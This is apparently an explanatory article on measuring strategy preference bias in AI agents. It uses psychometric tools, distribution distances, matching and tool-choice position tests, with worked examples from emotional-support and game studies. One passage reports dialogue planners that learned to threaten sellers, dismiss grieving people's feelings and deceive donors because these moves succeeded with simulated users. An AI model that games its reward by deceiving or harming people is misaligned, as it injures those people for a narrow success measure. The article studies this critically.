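# Measuring strategy preference bias in AI agents with psychometric methods

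## What counts as a preference and what counts as a bias

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over a series of steps, now usually chosen by a large language model. Most agents favour some kinds of move over others. Researchers who work on dialogue agents call this tendency strategy preference bias when it causes problems, and they measure it with methods from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing.

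Suppose an agent that comforts distressed people by text reassures them in 60% of its turns. To call that a bias, we would need to know not just the rate but also what the people had just written, what else the agent could have done, what its operators had told it to do, how many turns the 60% is based on, and whether the reassurance left anyone worse off.

A *strategy* is a named type of move an agent can make towards a goal. The usual list for emotional support comes from *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), which adapted it from a theory of helping skills. It has eight entries: questions, restatement, reflection of feelings, self-disclosure, affirmation and reassurance, suggestions, information, and "others". *EmoDynamiX* (2024), a later paper on predicting these strategies, describes reassurance as affirming the person's ideas, motivations and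 strengths. In a price negotiation, a strategy might be a counter-offer, and for a software agent it might be a call to one tool instead of another.

An agent's *choice distribution* is how often it picks each strategy across a set of situations, such as 60% reassurance, 20% questions and 20% suggestions. A *strategy preference* is a stable tendency to pick one strategy over another that remains after accounting for how well each suits the situation. It becomes a *strategy preference bias* when, judged against a stated standard, it worsens results or depends on features irrelevant to the task.

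Published usage is looser than this. *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses "preference bias" to mean the spread of a model's preference scores across the eight strategies, whatever the cause. *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to dialogue planners that rely on a narrow set of strategies when they were expected to show a balanced distribution or the variety of a human speaker. These standards differ, so an agent could do well on one and badly on the other.

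That is why the definition requires a stated standard. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) use bias in an old and neutral sense, as deviation from a standard, and point out that the same thing can deviate from one standard and meet another. Their example is a self-driving car trained only on Pittsburgh traffic, which may show no bias relative to driving in Pittsburgh but is biased relative to driving across the United States. They conclude that anyone who alleges a bias has to name the standard.

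Philosophers disagree about whether the word "bias" should imply blame. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, sets out two theories. On the functional view, a bias is whatever settles a question that the evidence leaves open. For instance, people see scenes as if lit from above, because the image on the retina fits many possible scenes. A bias of this kind can be useful. On the norm-theoretic view, which the philosopher Thomas Kelly developed, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm. Kelly also allows an innocuous sense of the word. *Bias*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that calling a coin biased is no criticism of the coin. *Comments on Kelly*, a reply to the book, disputes this split between a pejorative and a non-pejorative sense. Studies that measure agents can easily avoid the dispute by using "preference" for roughly the neutral, functional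 sense and "bias" for the pejorative one.

### Six ways to arrive at 60%

The situations may simply call for it. Liu and colleagues divide a support conversation into exploring the problem, comforting the person and helping them act, and different strategies suit each stage. In the test set that Kang and colleagues built from such conversations, reassurance is the recorded strategy in 7.6% of exploration turns and 24.1% of comforting turns. An evaluator who happened to sample mostly from the middle of conversations would therefore see more reassurance from a perfectly sensible agent. (Whether the situations could ever justify as much as 60% is another matter.)

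The options may also be equally good. Someone might write that they failed an exam after months of work, and reassuring them might help as much as putting their disappointment into words. The agent still has to do one or the other, and a consistent lean towards reassurance is then a preference in Johnson's functional sense, and there is nothing wrong with it. The lean may matter to someone who wants variety, but variety is a further standard that somebody would have to defend.

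Instructions and values can produce the same figure. An operator may have told the agent never to give medical advice, which rules out many suggestions. Danks and London describe a weapons system whose ethical module stops it from firing near a protected historical site. The system is biased compared with a neutral targeting algorithm, but its designers intended that bias. The list of strategies an agent chooses from can also reflect a design decision. Liu and colleagues left out a skill called "challenging", which means pointing out a person's discrepancies or irrational beliefs, because it usually takes professional experience. An agent that works from their list therefore never challenges anyone.

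The last explanation other than bias is a small sample. If turns are independent, an agent that offers reassurance in 40% of turns over the long run will still reach 60% or more in a sample of ten turns about one time in six. Over 200 turns, it would almost never reach 60%. But turns within a conversation are not independent, since an upset user may prompt reassurance several times in a row, so 200 turns from ten conversations carry less information than 200 turns from 200 conversations.

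Two other explanations do point to a fault. One is that the agent lacks the skill to use the alternatives. It may not recognise when to ask a question, or it may ask one clumsily. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, argue that the skew in emotional-support models comes from gaps in what the models learned in pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, and that unbalanced data in later training cannot fully explain it. They draw several answers from a model for each dialogue and sort the dialogues by whether the model chooses the recorded strategy always, sometimes or never. This is a reasonable way to locate missing skill, but a model that never matches the record might have chosen a different strategy that is equally good.

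An agent that gives terrible advice is right to avoid giving it, so relying heavily on reassurance may be its best available policy. The skew is reasonable given what the agent can do, but it is a failure compared with what a competent supporter would do for the same person. The remedy is to teach the agent to advise well, since forcing it to advise more often without that skill would make things worse.

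The other possible fault is that the agent follows an irrelevant feature. It might reassure people who write in lower case and ask questions of people who use full stops, or choose whichever strategy came first in its instructions. The resulting 60% could look ordinary in a summary.

### Same shares, different choices

We can learn little about an agent's bias from how often it uses each strategy overall, as a hypothetical example shows. Two agents each take 100 turns with the same people. Reassurance is the best response in 60 of each agent's turns, a question in 20, and a suggestion in 20. We assume for now that everyone agrees on which response is best in each turn.

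| What the turn calls for | Turns | Agent A: reassures / asks / suggests | Agent B: reassures / asks / suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 60 | 60 / 0 / 0 | 36 / 12 / 12 |
| A question | 20 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 12 / 4 / 4 |
| A suggestion | 20 | 0 / 0 / 20 | 12 / 4 / 4 |
| All turns | 100 | 60 / 20 / 20 | 60 / 20 / 20 |
| Choices that fit | | 100 | 44 |

The two choice distributions are identical, but Agent A makes the fitting choice every time. Agent B reassures in 60% of turns regardless of what the person has written, and its 44 fitting choices are the number expected by chance. An agent with the same totals would make only 20 fitting choices in 100 turns if it reassured in all 40 turns that called for something else and in only 20 of the 60 that called for reassurance.

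Counting hits does not solve the problem either, so one has to look at the rows. An agent that reassured on every turn would score 60 here and beat agent B, although its skew is more extreme and it is no more attentive to the person.

### Terms from psychological testing

Two terms from psychometrics also apply to AI agents. An *item* is one test situation, such as a message from a distressed person that the agent must answer. A *latent trait* is a property, such as ability or risk aversion, that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from many responses. A tendency to reassure would be a latent trait.

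In their review *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) treat a trait in a language model as a systematic pattern of responses and make no claim about an underlying mental state. They also warn that a model's responses depend strongly on wording and context, which casts doubt on the assumption that traits are stable, and that a trait such as personality may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

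The raw data form a table with one row per test-taker and one column per item, which Truong and Koyejo (2025) call the response matrix in *AI Measurement Science*. They note that in tests of agents, each test-taker is a model together with its scaffold, the surrounding program that handles tools, search and recovery from errors. A preference measured in an agent therefore belongs to the model and scaffold together. If the scaffold inserts "be encouraging" into every prompt, the same model might reassure half as often in another scaffold.

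To connect a latent trait to an observed choice, psychometricians commonly use the *logistic curve*,

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

which turns any number x into a probability between 0 and 1. Here x might be the strength of the agent's tendency to reassure minus the strength of the item's pull towards something else. When the two are equal, x is 0 and the agent reassures half the time. At x = 2 the probability is 0.88, and at x = −2 it is 0.12. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends: going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 3 to 4 adds only about 3. Items on which an agent nearly always or nearly never reassures thus reveal little about how strong its tendency is. Item response models build on this curve by estimating the agent's traits and the items' properties together.

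*Reliability* is the consistency of a measurement. If the agent reassures people in 60% of turns on Monday and 35% on Tuesday, with the same model and comparable people, there is no stable tendency to explain. *Validity* is whether a test measures what its users think it measures. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, if reassurance is always listed first and the agent always leans towards the first option, every run will show about 60% reassurance, but the rate will reflect the option's position rather than a preference for comforting people.

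Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, make a similar complaint about benchmark scores in general. A model may answer correctly through sound reasoning, memory or coincidence, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them. They propose varying the conditions systematically and observing how the model behaves. This is also the right approach for strategy choices, and it is more modest than the paper's ambition of a psychology of machines.

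### Matching before comparing

Test designers faced another form of the 60% problem long ago. If 70% of one group and 50% of another answer an exam question correctly, the designers have to work out whether the question is biased against the second group.

The textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* lists three possible explanations for such a gap. The groups may truly differ in the ability being tested. The exam may contain items that also measure something unintended, as when a mathematics question requires knowing the rules of baseball. Or something unrelated to the ability, such as different testing conditions, may have affected the scores. Only the last two count as bias.

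To distinguish a real difference between groups from a biased item, psychometricians first match people on the ability being measured. Suppose 80% of strong candidates and 40% of weak candidates answer a question correctly, whichever of two groups they belong to. If three quarters of the first group are strong but only a quarter of the second, the overall rates are 70% and 50%. Equally able people do equally well on the item, so the gap reflects the make-up of the groups. That make-up may result from unequal schooling, but rewriting the question would not fix that. If instead 80% of strong candidates in the first group and 60% in the second answered correctly, a difference would remain after matching. Psychometricians call this *differential item functioning*. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, a report from the Educational Testing Service, distinguish it from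 "impact", the raw gap between groups, and describe the principle as comparing the comparable.

The same method works for agents. Before comparing how often two agents reassure users, or how often one agent reassures two groups of users, researchers match the turns on what they called for. Suppose an agent reassures teenagers in 70% of turns and pensioners in 50%. If teenagers more often arrive in acute distress, the gap may disappear when equally distressed users are compared. If it remains, age or something correlated with it is affecting the agent's choice, and researchers still have to find out which factor it is and decide whether it is relevant before they call the difference a bias.

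Matching can hide a bias if the matching variable is itself biased. Exam designers often match test takers on their total score on the same exam, so an exam that is unfair throughout can make each of its items look fair. With agents, the matching variable is a judgement of what each turn called for. If the judges share the agent's bias towards reassurance, they will label most turns as calling for it, and the agent's choices will match the labels despite the bias.

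### Three tests

The first test is whether the choice changes when the situation should change it. For example, in one version of a turn a person has just mentioned trouble at work, and in another they have described the trouble fully and want to know what to do. A question suits the first version and a suggestion suits the second. Agent A would switch, but Agent B would still reassure 60% of the time in both. The change must also be in the right direction, since the agent described above with 20 fitting choices responds to the situation quite strongly, but wrongly. An agent instructed never to give suggestions will fail this test if judged by the person's need and pass if judged by its instructions, so evaluators need to state the standard before the test begins.

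Conversely, the second test checks whether the choice changes when an irrelevant feature changes. The tester keeps the person's problem fixed and alters the spelling, the name or the order of the options. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) applies this design to preference models, which score answers in place of human judges, using pairs of answers built to isolate one suspect feature at a time. It distinguishes skew, which is how often the model favours the answer with the feature, from miscalibration, which is how often the model and people disagree about the pair. People may also like the feature, in which case a skewed model only reflects their taste. The models went against the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, so shared taste cannot fully explain their choices. Human agreement is an imperfect standard, though, because people can also be swayed by things they would call irrelevant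 on reflection.

Another consideration is whether the skew makes anything worse, and for whom. When the options are equally good, even a strong preference does no harm and can be left alone. In emotional support, a skew towards either advice or comfort can do harm. Liu and colleagues observe that advice offered before exploring the problem, such as telling someone to go for a walk, may be offensive or even harmful, and that comfort with no push towards action may fail to improve how the person feels. Researchers could test for harm directly by randomly replacing some of the agent's reassurances with questions and comparing how distressed people are afterwards. Even that would miss slower harms, because someone can leave every conversation feeling better and never deal with the problem.

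A skew towards certain strategies may also harm people whom the score leaves out. Huang and colleagues added inappropriate strategies to the options of planners that learn by talking to simulated users. Over training, the planners used more threats in negotiation, minimised feelings more in emotional support and used more deception in appeals for charity, because these strategies succeeded with the simulated users. The skew improved the planners' own measure of success, but that measure left out the harm it would do to the seller they threaten, the grieving person whose feelings they dismiss and the donor they deceive.

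## Comparing an agent's choices with a reference distribution

The simplest way to look for a strategy preference is to compare how often an agent uses each strategy with an expected pattern. An evaluator labels each move with a strategy, calculates each strategy's share of the moves, and chooses a *reference distribution*, which is the set of shares to compare against. The evaluator then computes the distance between the two distributions and checks whether chance alone could have produced it. This method takes little effort and works on any log of conversations or tool calls, but most of its difficulties come from choosing the reference.

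### From moves to shares

A comparison of choices depends heavily on how the choices are labelled. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) had licensed therapists and May 2024 versions of chatbots answer the same two scripted scenarios, message by message. Two raters practised on shared passages until they largely agreed, then labelled the answers from a standard list of therapeutic interventions, sometimes giving one message several labels. On average, the therapists asked for elaboration 6.6 times and made 3.0 suggestions, while the chatbots asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions.

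Those figures are counts, and comparing shares can give a different result because the chatbots wrote more than three times as many words and used most types of intervention more often. Both groups named the client's emotions 1.4 times on average, but this was about 7% of the therapists' reported interventions and under 6% of the chatbots'. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the concern is that an agent does something too often or that it does it instead of something else.

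### Entropy and three distances

*Entropy* measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. If pᵢ is the share of strategy i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

With eight strategies, the entropy H ranges from 0 bits (the agent always uses the same one) to 3 bits (it uses all eight equally often), and 2 to the power H gives an effective number of strategies in use. Entropy is calculated without a reference distribution, so it doesn't show which strategy an agent overuses. If an agent reassures in 60% of turns and the labels are swapped so that it asks questions in 60% instead, the entropy stays the same.

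*Total variation distance* compares the agent's shares q with reference shares p:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

*RADIUS* (2026), a set of measures for simulated surveys, describes total variation distance as the smallest percentage of choices that would have to move to make the two distributions identical. This makes the distance easy to interpret, but it counts every percentage point equally. Moving five points from questions to threats counts the same as moving five from questions to suggestions, and a strategy's fall from 50% to 45% counts the same as a fall from 5% to zero.

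*Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how easily an observer could tell the two distributions apart:

KL(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average evidence, in bits, that a choice by the agent provides for having come from the agent rather than the reference. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) points out that a small divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, by Pinsker's inequality. The divergence changes when the agent and reference distributions swap places, and it becomes infinite if the agent uses a strategy that the reference lacks.

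*Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, m = ½(p + q):

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

In base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1. *GEMCo* (2026), which tests a stand-in for confidential counselling data, uses it to compare counsellors' strategies because small samples often contain no example of some strategy. *Likelihood-free Model Choice for Simulator-based Models with the Jensen–Shannon Divergence* (2022) proves that the square root of the divergence is a metric, so it obeys the triangle inequality. However, the divergence's values are hard to interpret and can overstate agreement. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models' survey answers with those of human security experts, and the models looked consistently better aligned under Jensen–Shannon than under a score based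 on chi-square.

None of these four numbers uses the order of the choices or the situations in which the agent made them.

### A worked example from 2023 models

Kang and colleagues published each strategy's share of three models' choices over 4,833 emotional-support turns, alongside the strategies the human supporters had used. The models date from 2023, so the figures are out of date, but they suit a worked example. The last four rows follow from the shares by the formulas above.

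| | Human supporters | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 16.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 19.6% |
| Restatement | 7.4% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Reflection of feelings | 12.0% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| Self-disclosure | 12.9% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Reassurance | 17.9% | 60.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |
| Suggestions | 16.1% | 20.7% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| Information | 11.9% | 2.8% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
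| Others | 5.2% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.91 | 1.73 | 1.78 | 2.71 |
| TV from human shares | 0 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| JS from human shares | 0 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| TV from equal shares | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

GPT-4 overused only two of the eight strategies, reassurance by 42.1 points and suggestions by 4.6. Its total variation distance from the human distribution is the sum of these, 46.7 points, which must equal its total shortfall on the other six. Reassurance therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the distance. Measured by entropy, GPT-4 used an effective 3.3 strategies and the humans used 7.5.

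The Kullback–Leibler divergence of GPT-4 from the human shares is 0.90 bits. If turns were independent, someone who saw only the strategy labels of ten GPT-4 turns would typically have odds of about 500 to 1 that they came from GPT-4 rather than the human supporters. The divergence of the human shares from GPT-4 is infinite because GPT-4's share of restatement is zero.

GPT-4 was closer to the humans than ChatGPT by total variation, but ChatGPT was closer by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which penalises GPT-4 more for abandoning restatement. The difference is small on both measures, and I would not draw a conclusion from it. LLaMA2-70B looks much closer on every measure, but its prompt included two worked examples and the other models' prompts had none, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

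### How much distance chance produces

Even an agent that draws at random from exactly the reference shares will score above zero in a finite sample. Suppose it chooses among five options with equal probability, 100 times. It should pick each option 20 times, but the typical miss is about 3.2 choices. Half the sum over five options is 8 choices in 100, a distance of 0.08. More generally, for n independent choices the expected distance is about

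½ Σ √(2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (πn)),

so four times as many choices halve it. An observed distance of 0.10 in that setting would be unremarkable.

For the human shares in the table, the noise floor is about 0.015 at 4,833 turns, far below all three models' distances. At 20 turns it would be about 0.23, so an agent that chose strategies in the same proportions as the human supporters would be expected to show a larger distance than LLaMA2-70B did.

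The formula assumes that choices are independent and that the reference is known exactly, and usually neither assumption holds. When the reference is itself a sample, evaluators can split the real data into halves, as *GEMCo* does, to measure how far apart two samples from the same source are. When choices come in sequences, evaluators can resample whole conversations rather than single turns. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) found that small nondeterministic variations in the probabilities a language model returns systematically inflate the estimated distance unless researchers correct for them.

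*RADIUS* reports both a distance, which measures how far an agent's choices are from the reference, and a significance test, which assesses whether the difference could be due to chance. Suppose the reference is equal shares among five options and an agent's shares are 22, 18, 20, 20 and 20%. The distance is 0.02. With 100 choices, the chi-square statistic is 0.4, well below the 5% threshold of 9.5. With 10,000 choices and the same shares, the statistic is 40, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the distance is still 0.02.

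The distance from the reference distribution can also be smaller than independent draws would usually produce. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six language models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, ten times in a row, while seeing their own earlier choices. Told to pick each letter with probability one half, Gemma 4 31B produced exactly five of each in all 48 of its sequences. Independent draws would do that in about 12. The model was balancing its choices within each sequence, which matched the stated probabilities exactly but made the last choice predictable from the first nine.

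### Equal shares

A reference distribution of equal shares requires no data, and it makes sense when the options are interchangeable, as with several tools that do the same job. Otherwise there is little reason to expect equal shares. The human supporters' choices in the table are 0.14 away from equal shares, but that alone doesn't show a bias.

An equal-shares reference also depends on how the list divides the strategies. With eight strategies, the expected share for reassurance is 12.5% of turns. If the list splits it into "affirmation" and "reassurance", the expected share for the two together rises to 22%, even though the agent's behavior has not changed.

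They do make a useful zero mark. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested how well 45 models could predict the spread of human answers to surveys and experiments. They scored each prediction as

100 × (1 − TV from the human shares / TV between human and equal shares),

so 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming equal shares. In practice they average the denominator over each dataset. The best model they tested scored 40.8 and ten scored below zero. On the simple form of this scale, LLaMA2-70B's strategy choices would score about −31 and GPT-4's about −246. Anyone who picked support strategies by rolling an eight-sided die would look more human than all three models in the table.

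### The shares of human practitioners

The shares of people choosing each strategy are a more defensible reference, since experienced people presumably have some reason for asking questions as often as they do. But it is hard to decide which people to measure, and on which tasks.

Kang and colleagues took their sample from ESConv, a public set of 1,300 support conversations. *SweetieChat* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) reports the shares for all of ESConv, including 20.7% questions, 15.4% reassurance and 18.2% "others". The two human references are 0.17 apart, almost exactly LLaMA2-70B's distance from one of them. Much of that gap comes from the catch-all category "others", but about 0.10 remains without it. GPT-4's skew is still clear when the reference changes (its distance becomes 0.52), but a skew the size of LLaMA2-70B's might not be.

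The shares shift further in a different setting. *What therapists do during guidance in individually tailored internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy* counted 5,858 therapist behaviours in written messages to people with depressive symptoms. Questions made up 4.6% and empathetic utterances 4.1%, while administrative matters and explaining the framework made up 25.6%. These shares would be a poor reference for an agent talking with someone whose partner has just left them.

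Human practice may also be poor. *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (2024) dealt with this by using high-quality and low-quality human therapy as separate references, which helps show whether a model deviates toward better or worse practice. Most of the models it tested asked fewer questions about experiences and emotions, as low-quality therapists do. They also reflected the client's words even more than high-quality therapists, who do so more than low-quality ones.

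*HEART* (2026) provides the most awkward evidence for using human choices as the standard. In that study, people and 16 language models continued the same 300 support dialogues. The models relied on a narrower set of strategies than people did. The gap between the most and least used of 15 strategies was 60 percentage points for humans and 71 to 80 for the model families. Yet human raters preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the human's in 35.8%, and the rest were ties. The original human replies from ESConv, the source of the human reference in the table above, ranked last on the leaderboard, below every model. The raters read the conversations rather than taking part in them, and *HEART* cautions that a reply can read well without helping. Still, if the reference replies rank last, an agent's distance from their strategy shares is weak evidence of a fault.

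### The shares of other models

Comparing models with one another is easy because they can all face identical situations. This is a reasonable way to catch a sudden change between two versions of an agent or to find an outlier, but it cannot reveal a bias the models share. GPT-4 and ChatGPT are only 0.15 apart in the table, so each would look fairly normal if the other were its reference.

Such agreement appears in newer models too. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, fitted small programs to the moves of four models and 411 people in rock-paper-scissors. The best-fitting programs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 each predicted the other two models' moves almost as well as those of their own model. The program fitted to humans predicted all the models less well, and the models' programs also predicted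 humans less well. Repeating the test on the same model adds even less information than testing another model. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, repeated runs gave nearly identical shares, so random variation could not explain the gap from the human experts.

### The mixed strategy of a game's equilibrium

In some games, game theory provides the reference distribution. A *mixed strategy* is a set of probabilities for choosing at random among moves, and in a *Nash equilibrium* no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. When an opponent can exploit predictable moves, the equilibrium often requires a mixed strategy.

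Foster used a game in which Row wants to match Column and Column wants to avoid it. Row picks Top or Bottom and Column picks Left or Right. The prizes in units are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Row k, Column 1 | Row 1, Column 2 |
| Bottom | Row 1, Column 2 | Row 2, Column 1 |

If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects 2 − p from Left and 1 + p from Right. These are equal only when p is ½, so at equilibrium Row plays Top half the time, whatever k is. By the same reasoning, Column plays Left with probability 1/k. Raising Row's own prize should therefore change Column's behaviour but not Row's, which most people find counterintuitive.

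The models seem to do the same. With k at 8, the six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies when they reasoned before answering. In a 2001 experiment by the economists Goeree and Holt, 96% of human subjects chose Top. With two options, total variation distance is the difference in the share choosing Top. The models' choices were therefore badly skewed relative to equilibrium, at a distance of 0.45 to 0.50, but ordinary relative to the human subjects, at less than 0.04.

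An advantage of the equilibrium over the references discussed so far is that researchers can measure how much an opponent could gain from an agent's departures from it. Foster used half of each model's replies to find an opponent's best response and the other half to measure what that response earned. Even when the models could call a random number generator, an opponent could earn roughly 4 to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of them. Claude Haiku 5.5 used the generator in nearly every decision, and opponents gained nothing measurable against it. Its choice shares differed from the equilibrium by 2.2 percentage points on average, while perfect play would have shown an error of 1.9 points from noise alone.

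However, equilibrium play is defensive and misses opportunities against a weak opponent. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability wins a third of rounds on average against any opponent, even a predictable one. Wang and colleagues had people and models play against 15 bots with exploitable patterns, for 300 rounds a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than the human players because they found the patterns sooner. They were right to depart from equilibrium to exploit those patterns.

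Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, altered the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors so that the equilibrium became ¼ rock, ½ paper and ¼ scissors. This is 0.17 away from equal shares, so equilibrium play can be distinguished from choosing each move equally often. They also examined the order of moves and found that the next move depended on the last result in 36 of 90 human players and 63 of 126 model runs. The shares alone don't show such patterns, since a player who endlessly repeats rock, paper, scissors, paper has exactly the equilibrium shares, yet an opponent who notices the sequence can win every round.

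The equilibrium is a poor substitute for human shares where nobody has collected any. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) had 4,500 people each play one of 1,500 newly invented games. In the average game, model agents with instructions based on a theory of human reasoning gave 1.38 times as much probability to the moves people made as the equilibrium did. Measuring a model's overall distance from "human" or "rational" choices can also average out opposite trends. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) sorted models' answers to classic psychology questions into rational, human-like and neither. More advanced and larger models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and more rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities. The models were from 2023 and 2024, but this problem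 with overall measures remains.

### Matching shares and choosing well

Two agents can have identical shares and still make very different choices, as agents A and B did, and published data support this. Random choice came closer to the human shares than any of Kang and colleagues' three models, but it matched the strategy recorded for the turn only 12.6% of the time. GPT-4 matched it 22.1% of the time, ChatGPT 20.5%, and LLaMA2-70B, which came closest of the three models to the human shares, 17.5%.

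Foster's experiment contains an even clearer case. When k is 2, the game is symmetrical and both players should choose each action half the time. Gemma 4 31B, playing Row, chose each action in exactly 50% of its 1,440 replies. The shares were equal because it always picked the action listed first in the prompt, and Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts.

Nor does good choice require a match, since the options may be equally good or the agent may meet a different mix of situations.

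Evaluators can partly correct for the mix. Take the human reassurance rates from Kang and colleagues' test sets again, 7.6% for exploring and 24.1% for comforting, and add the rate for the action stage, 21.1%. Imagine an agent with exactly these rates. If its conversations are 10% exploring, 80% comforting and 10% action, it will reassure in 22.2% of turns. Human supporters whose conversations are 60% exploring, 20% comforting and 20% action will reassure in 13.6%. The gap of nearly nine points comes entirely from the mix of situations. To remove it, the evaluator computes the rate rₛ within each situation s and applies one common set of weights wₛ to both sides:

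adjusted share = Σ wₛ rₛ.

Both come to 17.6% when each stage gets a third of the weight. Survey researchers similarly reweight respondents to match a population, and Hu and colleagues apply such weights in *SimBench* where they are available. Scholich and colleagues had the same protection without weighting because everyone answered the same script.

Reweighting still compares totals, so errors in different situations can cancel. An agent that ignored the stage and always drew from the human shares averaged over the three stages would have an adjusted distance of zero. Its distances from the humans within each stage would be about 0.20, 0.14 and 0.22, at least as large as many differences that researchers would report as findings. Comparing within situations is therefore better when there is enough data. However, splitting 300 turns three ways leaves only 100 in each comparison, which raises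 the noise floor from about 0.06 to 0.10 for shares like these.

Real agents respond to the situation, sometimes strongly. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) found that validation rose from 28.4% of a model's turns to 59.4% when the simulated user's estimated distress was high. The size of this rise is doubtful because the labels for validation were unreliable and a second model did not show it. The paper reports with more confidence that both models gave fewer instructions to distressed users. People adjust as well. In *Incongruent Positivity* (2025), 76.1% of human replies to severe concerns did not try to frame the problem positively, compared with 64.2% of replies to mild ones.

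Reweighting and comparing within situations adjust only for what the evaluator records, and a label like "comforting stage" covers many different turns. They can also adjust too much. An agent that constantly reassures people may keep them talking about their feelings, which puts more of its turns in the comforting stage, where reassurance is common. Matching on stage would then attribute the extra reassurance to the situation, even though the agent's preference for reassurance produced that situation.

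## Testing agents on options that are equally good

A skew in an agent's choices is hard to interpret when some options suit the situations better than others. Researchers can avoid this by giving the agent several options that do the same job, such as five weather services that can all answer the same question. They can then compare its choices with an equal split, and any skew beyond chance comes from the agent responding to something other than merit.

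An agent's apparent preference may come from the order of the options, since language models often favour particular places in a list. Testers control for this by repeating the question with the list rotated. For services A to E, the five orders are ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD, so every service appears once in every place. An agent that prefers A will pick it wherever it appears, while an agent that prefers the first place will pick a different service each time. However, A comes directly before B in four of the five lists, so rotation wouldn't remove an effect of neighbouring options.

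### Ten groups of interchangeable tools

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied this design to tool choice, using tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace of online services that programs can call. They grouped services with similar descriptions, had GPT-4 flag any that did a different job, and checked the groups by hand. This left ten groups of five, for tasks such as weather forecasting, language identification and geocoding (turning addresses into coordinates). GPT-4 then wrote 100 queries for each group, and the researchers removed those that favoured one provider. Each model received every query in all five rotations, reasoned briefly and called at most one tool, giving 500 trials per group.

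For each group, they calculated two total variation distances from equal shares. The tool index uses the share of choices that went to each tool, and the position index uses the share that went to each place in the list. The combined index is the average of the two. These are the results, averaged over the ten groups and three runs:

| Model | Tool index | Position index | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
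| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |

With 500 independent choices, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.04, so all seven models show a real skew. In the geocoding group, some services received up to ten times as many calls as others. Five models (all but GPT-3.5-turbo and ToolLLaMA) tended to favour the same tools.

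### Why the combined index misleads

Suppose an agent always picks service A. Its tool index is ½(0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.8, the highest possible score with five options. (With K options the maximum is 1 − 1/K, so scores from lists of different lengths need rescaling before comparison.) Rotation moves A through all five places, so each place gets 20% of the choices and the position index is 0. An agent that always picks the first place scores 0 for tools and 0.8 for position. A third agent tosses a coin before each choice, picking A on heads and the first place on tails, and scores 0.4 on each index. All three agents have a combined index of 0.4.

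These agents need different remedies. If an operator shuffles the list before each request, the agent that picks whichever service is listed first will spread its calls evenly over the services, but the agent that always picks A will still pick A.

The distinction also changes how real models rank. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ties with GPT-4.1 mini for the worst combined index but has the lowest tool index, so it would probably have chosen most evenly among the providers if the lists had been shuffled. Qwen3 235B has the best combined index by a wide margin, but only because its choices depend little on position. Its tool index is almost identical to GPT-4.1 mini's.

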